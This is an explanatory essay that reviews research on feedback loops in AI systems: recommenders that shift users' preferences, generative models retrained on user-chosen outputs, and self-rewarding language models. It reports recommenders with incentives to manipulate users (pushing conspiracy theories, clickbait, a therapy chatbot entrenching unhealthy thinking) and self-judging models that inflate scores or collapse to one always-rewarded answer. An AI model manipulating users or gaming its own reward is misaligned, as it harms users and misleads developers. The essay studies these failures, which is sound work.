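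Penalising departures from the two reference points largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but for the long-run recommender it was about 30%, which a company might not accept. The penalised recommenders scored high in the last two columns partly because training rewarded them for those scores.

A real company would have to train and check its recommender using estimated preferences. When Carroll and colleagues did both with their learned model of users, the model correctly ranked the penalised long-run recommender above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the unpenalised one's total across the three measures, giving 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. A company that relied on such an estimate might choose the better recommender and still underestimate how much harm the other would do. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting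 where the system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like this.

### Whose preferences should count

The penalty anchors the system to reference preferences, which someone has to choose. A recommender that held everyone to their initial tastes would be a poor one, because people have good reasons to change their minds. In their 2024 paper, the source of the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when its user's preferences can change.

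A recommender that learns from clicks over a long period uses the preferences a person has at the time of each click. This objective favours converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where preferences change once and irreversibly, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change if the converted user gives higher scores on average than the original user could. Judging everything by the user's final preferences is even more permissive, because it ignores his earlier objections.

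Using Charlie's initial preferences can trap him, though it seems safer. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking. It will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him approving of them.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also change them into someone who regrets it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that sticks to this initial ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps encouraging him even though he now hates the life.

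Another idea is to make the system short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from changing anyone. This removes the incentive to convert Bob, who objects at first, but not the incentive to show clickbait, which brings clicks now and erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead. Neither a long nor a short horizon is safe in general, because some kinds of influence benefit the system only later and others do harm later.

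The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the user would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing meets this standard. The standard would also often rule out teaching and therapy, which are meant to change the person.

Bob's original preferences seem to deserve priority because the story involves conspiracy theories, which are bad for him. The mathematics would be the same if the system had introduced him to a sport that he first hated and then loved. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They remain fairly hopeful, since people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

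### What happens to real users

Most of these models are simulations whose users change because the researchers wrote a rule that changes them. Evidence about real people is more mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Tien Nguyen and others of a film-rating site, which found that the films the site recommended and the films users rated both became less diverse over time. They also cite a 2015 study by Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, which found that people's own choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to create echo chambers.

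Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West describe a similar conflict in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Automated accounts that follow every recommendation end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as from other websites. The paper uses a simulation to argue that both findings can be true. If most people find such content of little use, they will ignore it, and the recommender can learn to show it less. Automated accounts have no preferences, so they don't limit the feedback in this way.

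Experiments can test more directly whether recommendations change people. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube, altering the recommendations to create the filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. They report that recommending more partisan videos had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes in the short term.

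This is good evidence against the idea that a partisan feed quickly radicalises most people who see it. It is weaker evidence against slow drift, because participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. If each experiment had about 2,200 participants in two equal groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. An effect a tenth of that size would almost certainly go undetected in one session. It could matter if it recurred every day and accumulated, though the experiments don't show that it would accumulate.

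A longer experiment did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up in some participants' feeds and down in others', without removing any. Northeastern Global News reports that participants who saw more of these posts felt about two points cooler towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

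The two results are compatible, since one concerns political attitudes after a single session and the other concerns feelings about opponents after ten days of hostile or less hostile posts. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising the size of the effect on X, because the researchers measured it over a short period in the most heated part of the campaign. The effect also can't keep growing at the same rate, because at two points every ten days, someone who started out neutral would reach the bottom of the scale in about eight months. Something presumably stops this, but the experiment was too short to show where.

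Both experiments changed the feed and measured political attitudes or feelings, but neither tested a whole feedback loop. Those attitudes and feelings differ from an appetite for partisan videos or hostile posts, since a person could come to dislike the other party more and still get tired of reading about it. Runaway would require the altered feed to make people want more of the same content, and their clicks to then make the feed more extreme.

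Platforms are in the best position to test this, because they control the recommender and can follow users for months. Kalimeris and colleagues report that one remedy tested at Facebook, reducing exposure to potentially objectionable videos in a large recommender, increased engagement by up to 2%. This suggests that weakening the loop doesn't always reduce engagement, but engagement alone can't show whether users' tastes had drifted. To measure drift, a platform could let the recommender keep learning from one group of users while freezing it for another, then offer both groups the same random selection of videos several months later.

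## Generative models retrained on what users choose

When a company retrains a generative model on the outputs users liked, their choices change what the model makes for them to choose from next, whereas a recommender system can only choose among videos that someone has already made. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of the one she prefers. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, includes only pictures that users enlarged.

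Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* to introduce a mathematical model of repeated retraining. Users' preferences stay fixed in the model, which makes it a useful baseline for cases where they change.

### When preferences stay fixed

Each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$ that is the same in every round. A user sees $K$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. With two outputs, this is the formula RLHF uses for comparisons. The next model learns to produce outputs in the same proportions as users pick them.

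Suppose a model at first produces two kinds of picture in equal numbers, and users choose between two pictures at a time. If they pick the first kind over the second 55% of the time, the first kind makes up about 88% of the output after 20 rounds of retraining and over 99% after 50. Users would still pick the second kind in 45% of direct comparisons, but by then they would rarely see the two kinds together.

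When $K$ is very large, each round changes the probability of an output to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ under } p_t}$$

Gene frequencies follow the same equation under selection, with $e^{r}$ as fitness. Over $t$ rounds, retraining multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescales them. Ferbach and colleagues point out that RLHF gives the same result if the weight $\lambda$ on its penalty is $1/t$. A company that keeps retraining on popular outputs is therefore doing something like RLHF with a penalty that weakens each round, even if it has never built a reward model.

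They prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. This average approaches the highest value available at the start, and the variance falls to zero. If the original model had some chance of producing outputs with the highest reward, the final model produces only those, in their original proportions, so its outputs vary only in ways that users are indifferent to.

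To illustrate this, they retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and frogs. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded confidence in any class, the proportions of the ten classes still grew increasingly unequal, because a classifier is surer about some classes than others. Making two thirds of each training set real pictures kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

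In all these cases the evaluator is fixed, and its small biases have large effects only because selection repeats.

### When preferences follow the output

Wei and colleagues start from the same choice rule and let preferences move. They describe each output by a vector of features $\varphi(x)$ with length 1, and users' preferences by a vector $w_t$ with length at most 1. The reward is the dot product $w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$, which is large when the output has the features users currently like. From $K$ candidates, users pick the $k$-th with probability

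$$\frac{e^{\tau\, w_t\cdot\varphi(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau\, w_t\cdot\varphi(x_j)}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly choices favor the candidate with the higher reward. A candidate whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of comparisons when $\tau$ is 1, as in RLHF, and 99.3% when $\tau$ is 5.

The company then retrains the model on a mixture. A fraction $\eta$ of the training data consists of outputs that users chose, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, such as a collection of real photographs:

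$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which users' choices multiply the share of $x$, and it is above 1 for outputs that win comparisons more often than chance. Finally, users' preferences move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's output, by the rule given for the letter-writer.

A two-item example shows how this differs from the fixed case. A model produces 60% planes and 40% cats. Their feature vectors, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are perpendicular, so liking one implies nothing about liking the other. Users like both equally, so $w_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$. They choose between two pictures at a time with $\tau = 1$, $\beta$ is 0.2, and there is no reference data.

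In the first round, users choose at random, so the shares of planes and cats stay at 0.6 and 0.4. But because users have seen more planes than cats, their preference for planes rises to $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.52$, and their preference for cats falls to 0.48.

In the second round, 36% of pairs contain two planes and 48% contain one of each. Planes win $1/(1+e^{-0.04})$, or 51%, of the mixed pairs, so their new share is $0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.51$, about 0.605. The planes' higher frequency has produced a preference for them, which now increases their frequency further.

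| Round | Planes' share, no reference data | Preference for planes | Planes' share, 30% reference data | Preference for planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.570 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 0.537 | 0.551 | 0.521 |
| 5 | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.516 | 0.521 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.918 | 0.508 | 0.511 |

The last two columns show results with added reference data, half planes and half cats. Without reference data, cats almost disappear by round 20, although nobody preferred planes at the start. If preferences had stayed fixed, the shares would have remained at 60% and 40%.

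The more common category can take over even if users initially prefer the other one. If users start out favouring cats by 0.6 to 0.4, the planes' share falls to about 54% over the first five rounds. By then, users have seen so many planes that they slightly prefer them, and planes eventually take over. If the users' starting preference had stayed fixed, cats would have taken over instead.

The company would have trouble noticing anything wrong, because users' average reward from the output rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.91 at round 20. The output still scores 0.5 by users' original preferences.

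### Lock-in

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, retraining stops changing the shares only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward. Each item therefore has an equilibrium in which the model produces, and users want, only that item. The two-item example also has an equilibrium with an even split and even preferences, but the system leaves it if either item gains even a small lead.

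They also prove that an item locks in if it starts with a large enough share and users' preferences start close enough to its features. The combined share of its rivals then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. These conditions are strict in the example, where planes would need more than 95% of the output at the start and the preference vector would have to lie within 0.25 of $(1,0)$. The proof doesn't cover a 60% share, but calculating the rounds one by one shows that it is enough. According to the abstract, the item with an initial advantage eventually dominates, which is a stronger claim than the one they prove.

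An item's share has an upper limit, unlike tail length in Lande's model, and a preference vector can't become longer than 1, so the process speeds up and then slows as fewer competing items remain. An item that has disappeared can't come back, since each new share is a multiple of the old one, and the equations include no way for a new output to appear.

### How much reference data is enough

Reference data anchor the trait, because they enter every training set regardless of what users chose. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of them there is only one equilibrium, and the system approaches it from any starting point. Their condition is

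$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where $L_p$ and $L_w$ are upper limits on how strongly one round of choices responds to a change in the shares and in the preferences. These limits grow extremely fast with $\tau$. When $\tau$ is 1, users' choices may supply at most 0.28% of the training data. When $\tau$ is 5, the value in most of the experiments, they may supply about one part in ten billion.

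A real system would probably need much less reference data, since the condition covers the worst case. In the two-item example, suppose planes have the same slight lead in both share and preference. One round of choices multiplies their lead in share by 1.25, and mixing in reference data split evenly between the two items then reduces that lead to a fraction $\eta$ of its size. The lead shrinks if $1.25\,\eta$ is below 1, so a little over 20% reference data is enough to restore an even split. With 10%, there are still two possible outcomes, and planes end up with about 87% of the output if they start ahead.

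The adaptation rate $\beta$ appears in neither condition. Users who adapt slowly take longer to reach the same end state, if nothing else influences their taste.

Users' taste can also be anchored. Suppose that in every round users also move 20% of the way back towards their original, even preferences, perhaps because they look at pictures from other sources. Planes still take over if there is no reference data, because the pull only weakens users' preference for planes, and retraining compounds even a weak preference. But the pull reduces the reference data needed for an even split from 20% to about 11%.

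Ferbach and colleagues provide a more practical guarantee. With $K$ candidates per choice, an output can multiply its share by at most $K$ in a round, even if it wins every comparison. They use this to limit how far the model can move from the reference distribution when $\eta$ is below $1/K$. Under the same reasoning, if the model starts at the reference distribution, no output can ever become more than

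$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K}$$

times as common as it is there. With four candidates and 10% user-chosen data, the limit is 1.5, so a class that makes up 10% of the reference data can't exceed 15% of the output. They proved their result for fixed preferences, but the limit on each round holds whatever users want, so it also applies when preferences drift. With four candidates and 25% or more user-chosen data, it gives no protection.

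### Experiments with images and text

Wei and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10. In each round the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on the resulting mixture. A fixed classifier supplied the features. They set $\tau$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 0.01, and used so many candidates per choice that $K$ was effectively infinite.

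When the simulated users initially wanted only planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds without reference data. When they initially wanted only cats, cats came to dominate. With DDPM, an older type of image generator, the share of planes rose more slowly, reaching 58–59% after ten rounds in each of three runs, and the pictures became visibly blurrier. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, also shifted toward users' preferences on AG News, a collection of news items on four topics. When users wanted sports, over 90% of its output was about sports after ten rounds.

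Adding real reference data with equal numbers of each class reduced the concentration. The share of planes levelled off at around 50% when half the training data was real, and all ten classes stayed close to equal when 90% was real.

These results show that retraining on choices can make a real network's output collapse. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of changing preferences, because every run began with users who wanted a single class. A fixed preference for planes would also have produced planes, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues. With $\beta$ at 0.01, about 82% of the starting preference remains after 20 rounds.

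When Wei and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.3, planes took over more slowly. At first the output was a mixture of ten classes, and its average features were only about 0.1 in each direction. Users who moved towards that average became nearly indifferent, so their choices had less effect until planes had become common. Drift therefore initially slowed lock-in here. A direct test of the loop would start with indifferent users and unequal classes, as the two-item example does, and compare runs with and without preference drift.

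The evidence for a single equilibrium has a similar weakness. With 90% reference data, the runs that began with a preference for planes and for cats ended with similar class proportions, all nearly equal. But after 20 rounds, one set of users must still have wanted mostly planes and the other mostly cats. The models' outputs looked alike because the users' choices supplied only a tenth of the training data. At that rate, it would take hundreds of rounds to see whether the users' preferences converged too. The theorem doesn't apply to these runs anyway, since a tenth is about a billion times more than it allows.

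### Choosing the reference data

Real data can be expensive, especially for rare classes, so Wei and colleagues propose a method for finding the cheapest reference data that keep protected classes above a minimum share. For each of a range of $\eta$ values, the method uses linear programming to find the cheapest mixture that meets the minimum even if users never choose the protected classes.

The goal in the main test was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output, although users initially wanted only planes. The assigned costs were 25 to 30 per picture for these four classes and 1 for planes and cars.

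| Reference data | User-chosen fraction | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 0.50 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal classes | 0.20 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mixture met all four targets and cost a third less than the equal mixture that also met them. Each training set holds 5,000 pictures, and 8% of that is 400. The method buys 400 pictures of each protected class, which costs 44,000, and fills the remaining places with 43 cheap pictures of cars.

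If the model reproduces its training data exactly, this keeps each protected class at 8% in every round, even if the system never reaches an equilibrium. The guarantee holds however preferences change, because those 400 pictures are there even if users choose none of that class. But it protects only the classes the designer lists. The designed mixture contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so users' choices alone decide whether those survive.

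It also depends on the model reproducing the proportions in its training data, which GPT-2 did not do. Even when trained only on reference data with equal numbers of each topic, it produced the topics unequally. Wei and colleagues wanted at least 15% of its output to be world news, so they raised the target in their calculation to 40% to compensate. World news then made up about 40% of the training data but only 14% of the output. An equal mixture of topics with the same fraction of user-chosen text cost a quarter less and produced 12% world news. With a model like this, a company would have to measure the output in each round and adjust the data accordingly.

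### Whether users would behave this way

Like most of the recommender simulations, these experiments involved no people, and a formula updated the preferences after each round. Some evidence suggests that people's judgments shift when they use AI systems, but it would take more specific evidence to show that those judgments move a constant fraction of the way towards the system's current output.

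The direction of the drift matters most. In the two-item example, if users tired of planes as fast as the example assumes they warm to them, their preference after one round would be 0.48 for planes and 0.52 for cats. The planes' share would then fall to about 0.595 in the second round instead of rising to 0.605. Some recommender models include this kind of boredom, but Wei and colleagues' basic model does not.

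The paper discusses variations in which users respond less to output that is very different from what they like, or respond at a rate that depends on how similar it is. The single-item equilibria remain in all of these variations, because users who already want exactly what they are getting have no reason to change. Whether a system that starts with varied output reaches one of these equilibria depends on how users respond, and the paper leaves that analysis for later work.

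A single preference vector also represents all users. Real users disagree, and a shared model would expose each group to output that the other group had chosen. Wei and colleagues give equations for this case but don't solve them. The groups might converge on one taste, or a minority might stop using the product, though the equations don't include users leaving.

The fixed features hide some changes. In the experiments, they record which class a picture seems to belong to, so a model could keep producing all ten classes while every plane came to look the same. Similarly, in the theory, users can't tell apart two items with identical features, and any mixture of the two can persist. In practice, training errors could still eliminate one of them without changing any number the system tracks. The DDPM pictures were visibly blurred, but class shares alone wouldn't have revealed it.

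Someone judging drafts of a business letter for polish may at first go by tone and length, then learn to notice a stock phrase that she had never paid attention to. This would add a feature to her criterion, but a vector with fixed features can represent only changes in their weights. The new feature could also work against lock-in, since people often tire of a phrase once they notice it.

### When models train on each other's output

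A picture that one company's users chose may end up in another company's training data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that learn from each other's output as well as their own. Each model has its own users, whose preferences stay fixed. The paper proves that if both models train on enough real data, the pair settles at a single stable point.

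They then consider one company adding more user-chosen data at that point. This improves the output, by its users' standards, if the model trains only on its own output and real data, but it can make the output worse when there are two models.

Suppose the users of a captioning model choose captions that are one unit more accurate but one unit less plain. An image model trains on these captions, and the captioning model then trains on captions for its images. If each loss of plainness causes another half as large in the next round, the total loss is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ units. Suppose also that the image model handles ornate captions badly, so each unit of plainness lost makes the captions 0.8 units less accurate. Accuracy then changes by $1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6$ units, so the captions become less accurate even though users chose the more accurate ones.

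Zhang and colleagues' own numerical example, also with a text model and an image model, shows the same reversal in the effect of curation. With their numbers, however, the two models would never reach the stable point, because each round of retraining multiplies part of any deviation from it by about −1.6. The reversal doesn't depend on this instability, since it also occurs in the caption example, which has weaker feedback and does settle.

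They also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Half of each training set was real images and half was images users had chosen. They then added 2,000 more chosen images to each of the warm model's training sets, raising the user-chosen share to 60%. The extra images improved the warm model's output by its own users' standards when no more than 30% of its generated training data came from the cool model, but made it worse when much more did.

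The second result is less surprising than the caption example, because some of the added pictures came from a model whose users wanted the opposite. It still matters, because a company that collects popular pictures from the web may not know whose taste made them popular. Zhang and colleagues call their set-up a stress test, and under the most extreme preferences the pictures became almost a single colour.

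A final experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One was meant to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, but each trained entirely on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each model scored clearly higher when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the other's kind of text. A company that tracks a single benchmark might therefore not notice when its model starts to pick up another group's preferences.

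## Language models that judge their own training data

Human choices are slow and costly to collect, so some developers have a language model score its own answers and then train it on the ones it scored highest. Because the same network is both the policy and the judge model, training it to write differently may also change how it judges, and its new judgments then determine what it learns to write next.

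### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave an early demonstration with Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023. They first trained it on human-written answers to 3,200 requests, and on 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with people's rankings. Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
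2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored each answer out of 5 three times, following a written guide, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

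The resulting model did both the writing and the judging in the next round.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The last column shows how often the model ranked two answers the same way people did.

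The first model learned only from the human data, so the loop ran twice. In those two rounds the win rate doubled and the judging improved slightly, although the researchers added no new examples of judging. But the answers became 2.3 times as long, and judge models tend to favour long answers, so length may explain part of the gain. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers' own preferences also moved towards the later models. Scores on standard tests mostly held steady or fell, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the score dropped from 57.5 to 53.1.

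The growth in length doesn't show that the criterion moved, since a fixed bias towards long answers would have the same effect.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gave the model a third role besides writing and scoring answers. The model compared two of its own judgments of the same answer and picked the more accurate one, and training then made it more likely to judge that way. The experiment started from Llama 3 8B and ran for four rounds, but trained the model's judging only in the first two. To keep answers short, the researchers used the shortest answer with a near-top score as the preferred one and the longest answer with a near-bottom score as the rejected one.

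The average response length stayed near 2,000 characters. The win rate on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without training the judge reached 35.5%.

The researchers also had the judge rescore answers from the original model to check whether its standards had shifted. After two rounds, its average score for such answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The model had also become biased when comparing judgments, picking the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training was therefore teaching the judge to score generously and making the model more likely to approve of generous judgments.

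A judge that raises every score equally doesn't change what DPO rewards, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. But the paper reports that as scores approached the maximum, improvements became harder to detect. It is less clear whether the judge got better or worse at ordering answers. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51% before the loop to 57% after four rounds, but with so few pairs each figure could be off by about 7 points.

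### Whether models favour their own writing

The loop can run away only if learning to write in a certain style also makes the judge score that style higher. Research on self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own text, is indirectly relevant.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. For every pair of models, the two models' preferences for their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. If both had judged only by quality and agreed on it, the total would have been 100%.

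GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly in proportion to their ability to recognise their own text. This resembles the stalk-eyed fly experiment, where breeding for one trait changed another. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they say the correlation doesn't prove it.

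A judge may also vote for its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. To separate this from favouritism, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse and replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own worse answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than for the replacements. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for on average about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

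The effect did not vanish, however. On the same benchmark, the smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, no more often than it voted for the replacements. The largest one tested did so only 22.3% of the time, but that was 11.9 points more often than it voted for the replacements. Among these models, better judges showed more real favouritism, even though they made fewer mistakes.

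Later results also differ between judges and tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers 0.32 to 2.94 positions higher than the rest of the panel did. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone.

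In the self-rewarding loop, all four candidate answers come from the same model, so a judge's preference for its own text over other models' text can't drive the loop. The judge would have to give higher scores to the answers most typical of the model. This would happen if judges favour text they find predictable, an explanation that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) attributes to Wataoka and colleagues. Training on an answer makes similar text more predictable to the model, so it would favour that text more the next time it judged.

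*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If training fits these scores exactly, each round raises every probability to some power above 1 and rescales the results. With a power of 2, an answer that starts out three times as likely as its rival becomes nine times as likely after one round and 81 times after two. The paper gives theoretical guarantees for this kind of training. But the score uses no information from outside the model, so the loop can help only where the most likely answers are already good.

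### Preference leakage between related models

A judge's preferences can also reach a different network through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Preference Leakage*) collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. They trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then used the large models to compare the students.

The leakage score measures how much higher each student's win rate is when its own teacher judges than its average under both teachers. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers and Mistral 7B as the base model for both students, the score was 23.6%. If the students were evenly matched, this would mean that each won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did.

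| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference lasted through an extra generation, since the final student never saw the judge's own answers. But the effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because those two models reward similar styles.

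The judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, and sometimes worse. The answers still carried traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style can influence a judge that cannot identify the author.

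In another test, the teachers only chose between pairs of answers that the student had written, and the student trained on their choices by DPO. This setup is closer to the self-rewarding loop, and it produced a leakage score of just 5.2%. However, that score is for one round, while the self-rewarding loop repeats the process.

### Shared weights and genetic covariance

Shared weights can couple trait and criterion much as linked genes do in Lande's model. Let $z$ be how polished a model's answers are and $y$ how strongly it favours polish when it judges, both of which depend on the weights. If training adjusts the weights to raise $z$, with pressure $s$ and step size $\eta$, then for small steps

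$$\Delta z = \eta\, s\, \lVert\nabla z\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \Delta y = \eta\, s\, (\nabla z\cdot\nabla y)$$

where $\nabla z$ and $\nabla y$ list how much each weight affects $z$ and $y$. These equations have the same form as Lande's, with $\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2$ in place of the genetic variance $G$ and $\nabla z\cdot\nabla y$ in place of the covariance $B$. With separate weights for writing and judging, the second product would be zero.

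The comparison with mate choice fails in several ways. Mate choice makes the genetic covariance positive, but no similar process determines the sign of $\nabla z\cdot\nabla y$. Learning to write polished answers could therefore leave the judge's preference for polish unchanged or even reduce it. The coupling may also be useful. Yuan and colleagues' judge came to agree with people slightly more often, even though the loop had trained it only on answers.

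The genetic covariance between ornament and preference disappears once every male has the same ornament. A single network has no population to become uniform, so the coupling between how it writes and how it judges needn't fade this way. Selection in Lande's model never acts directly on the preference, whereas Meta-Rewarding trains the judge directly, using comparisons that the same network produces.

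### Rewarding the majority answer

For problems with a single correct answer, a model can learn from its own answers without written judgments. It answers each question many times, and training rewards every attempt that reaches the most common answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, with the rest spread over many other answers. If the model answers often enough for a vote among its answers to reflect these shares, the wrong answer wins. Suppose each round of training then multiplies the winning answer's odds by 1.2.

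| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 62.4% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| 10 | 80.5% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

At the start, a batch of 32 attempts would almost certainly contain the right answer, and someone with a way of checking could find it. By round 20, only about half of such batches would contain it.

A vote among just 32 attempts is less predictable. The wrong answer would win about 63% of the first votes, so a few lucky rounds could put the right answer ahead. But each time the vote rewards the wrong answer, that answer becomes more common and later votes become more consistent. Once the wrong answer made up 62% of attempts and the right answer 22%, the wrong answer would win more than 99% of votes.

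*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, add a pull of strength $c$ towards giving all answers equally often. Their basic model rewards each answer in proportion to its current share. With ten possible answers, one answer always takes over when $c$ is below 0.1. When $c$ is above about 0.28, the model ends up giving all ten equally often, which is also useless. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting shares.

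This pull anchors the model, but it doesn't depend on which answer is right. Hwang and Hwang prove that it keeps the answers in their original order, so it can keep the right answer in the samples but can't move that answer ahead of a more common wrong one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they instead used a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but a single attempt was right less often than with the plain vote.

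### Gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way, taking a vote among 32 attempts at each problem. They trained it on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competitions. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the sets, this matched the same algorithm's accuracy when given the correct answers.

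The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy rose for roughly the first 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. At about that time, the reward jumped, as did the model's divergence from its starting point, even though training included a small penalty for divergence. By the end, the model produced near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

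The 40% example can't explain this, because each problem would still end up with its own answer, right or wrong. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, and if it gives one answer to all of them, it always agrees with itself and earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, learning to give the same answer every time may be easier than learning the mathematics.

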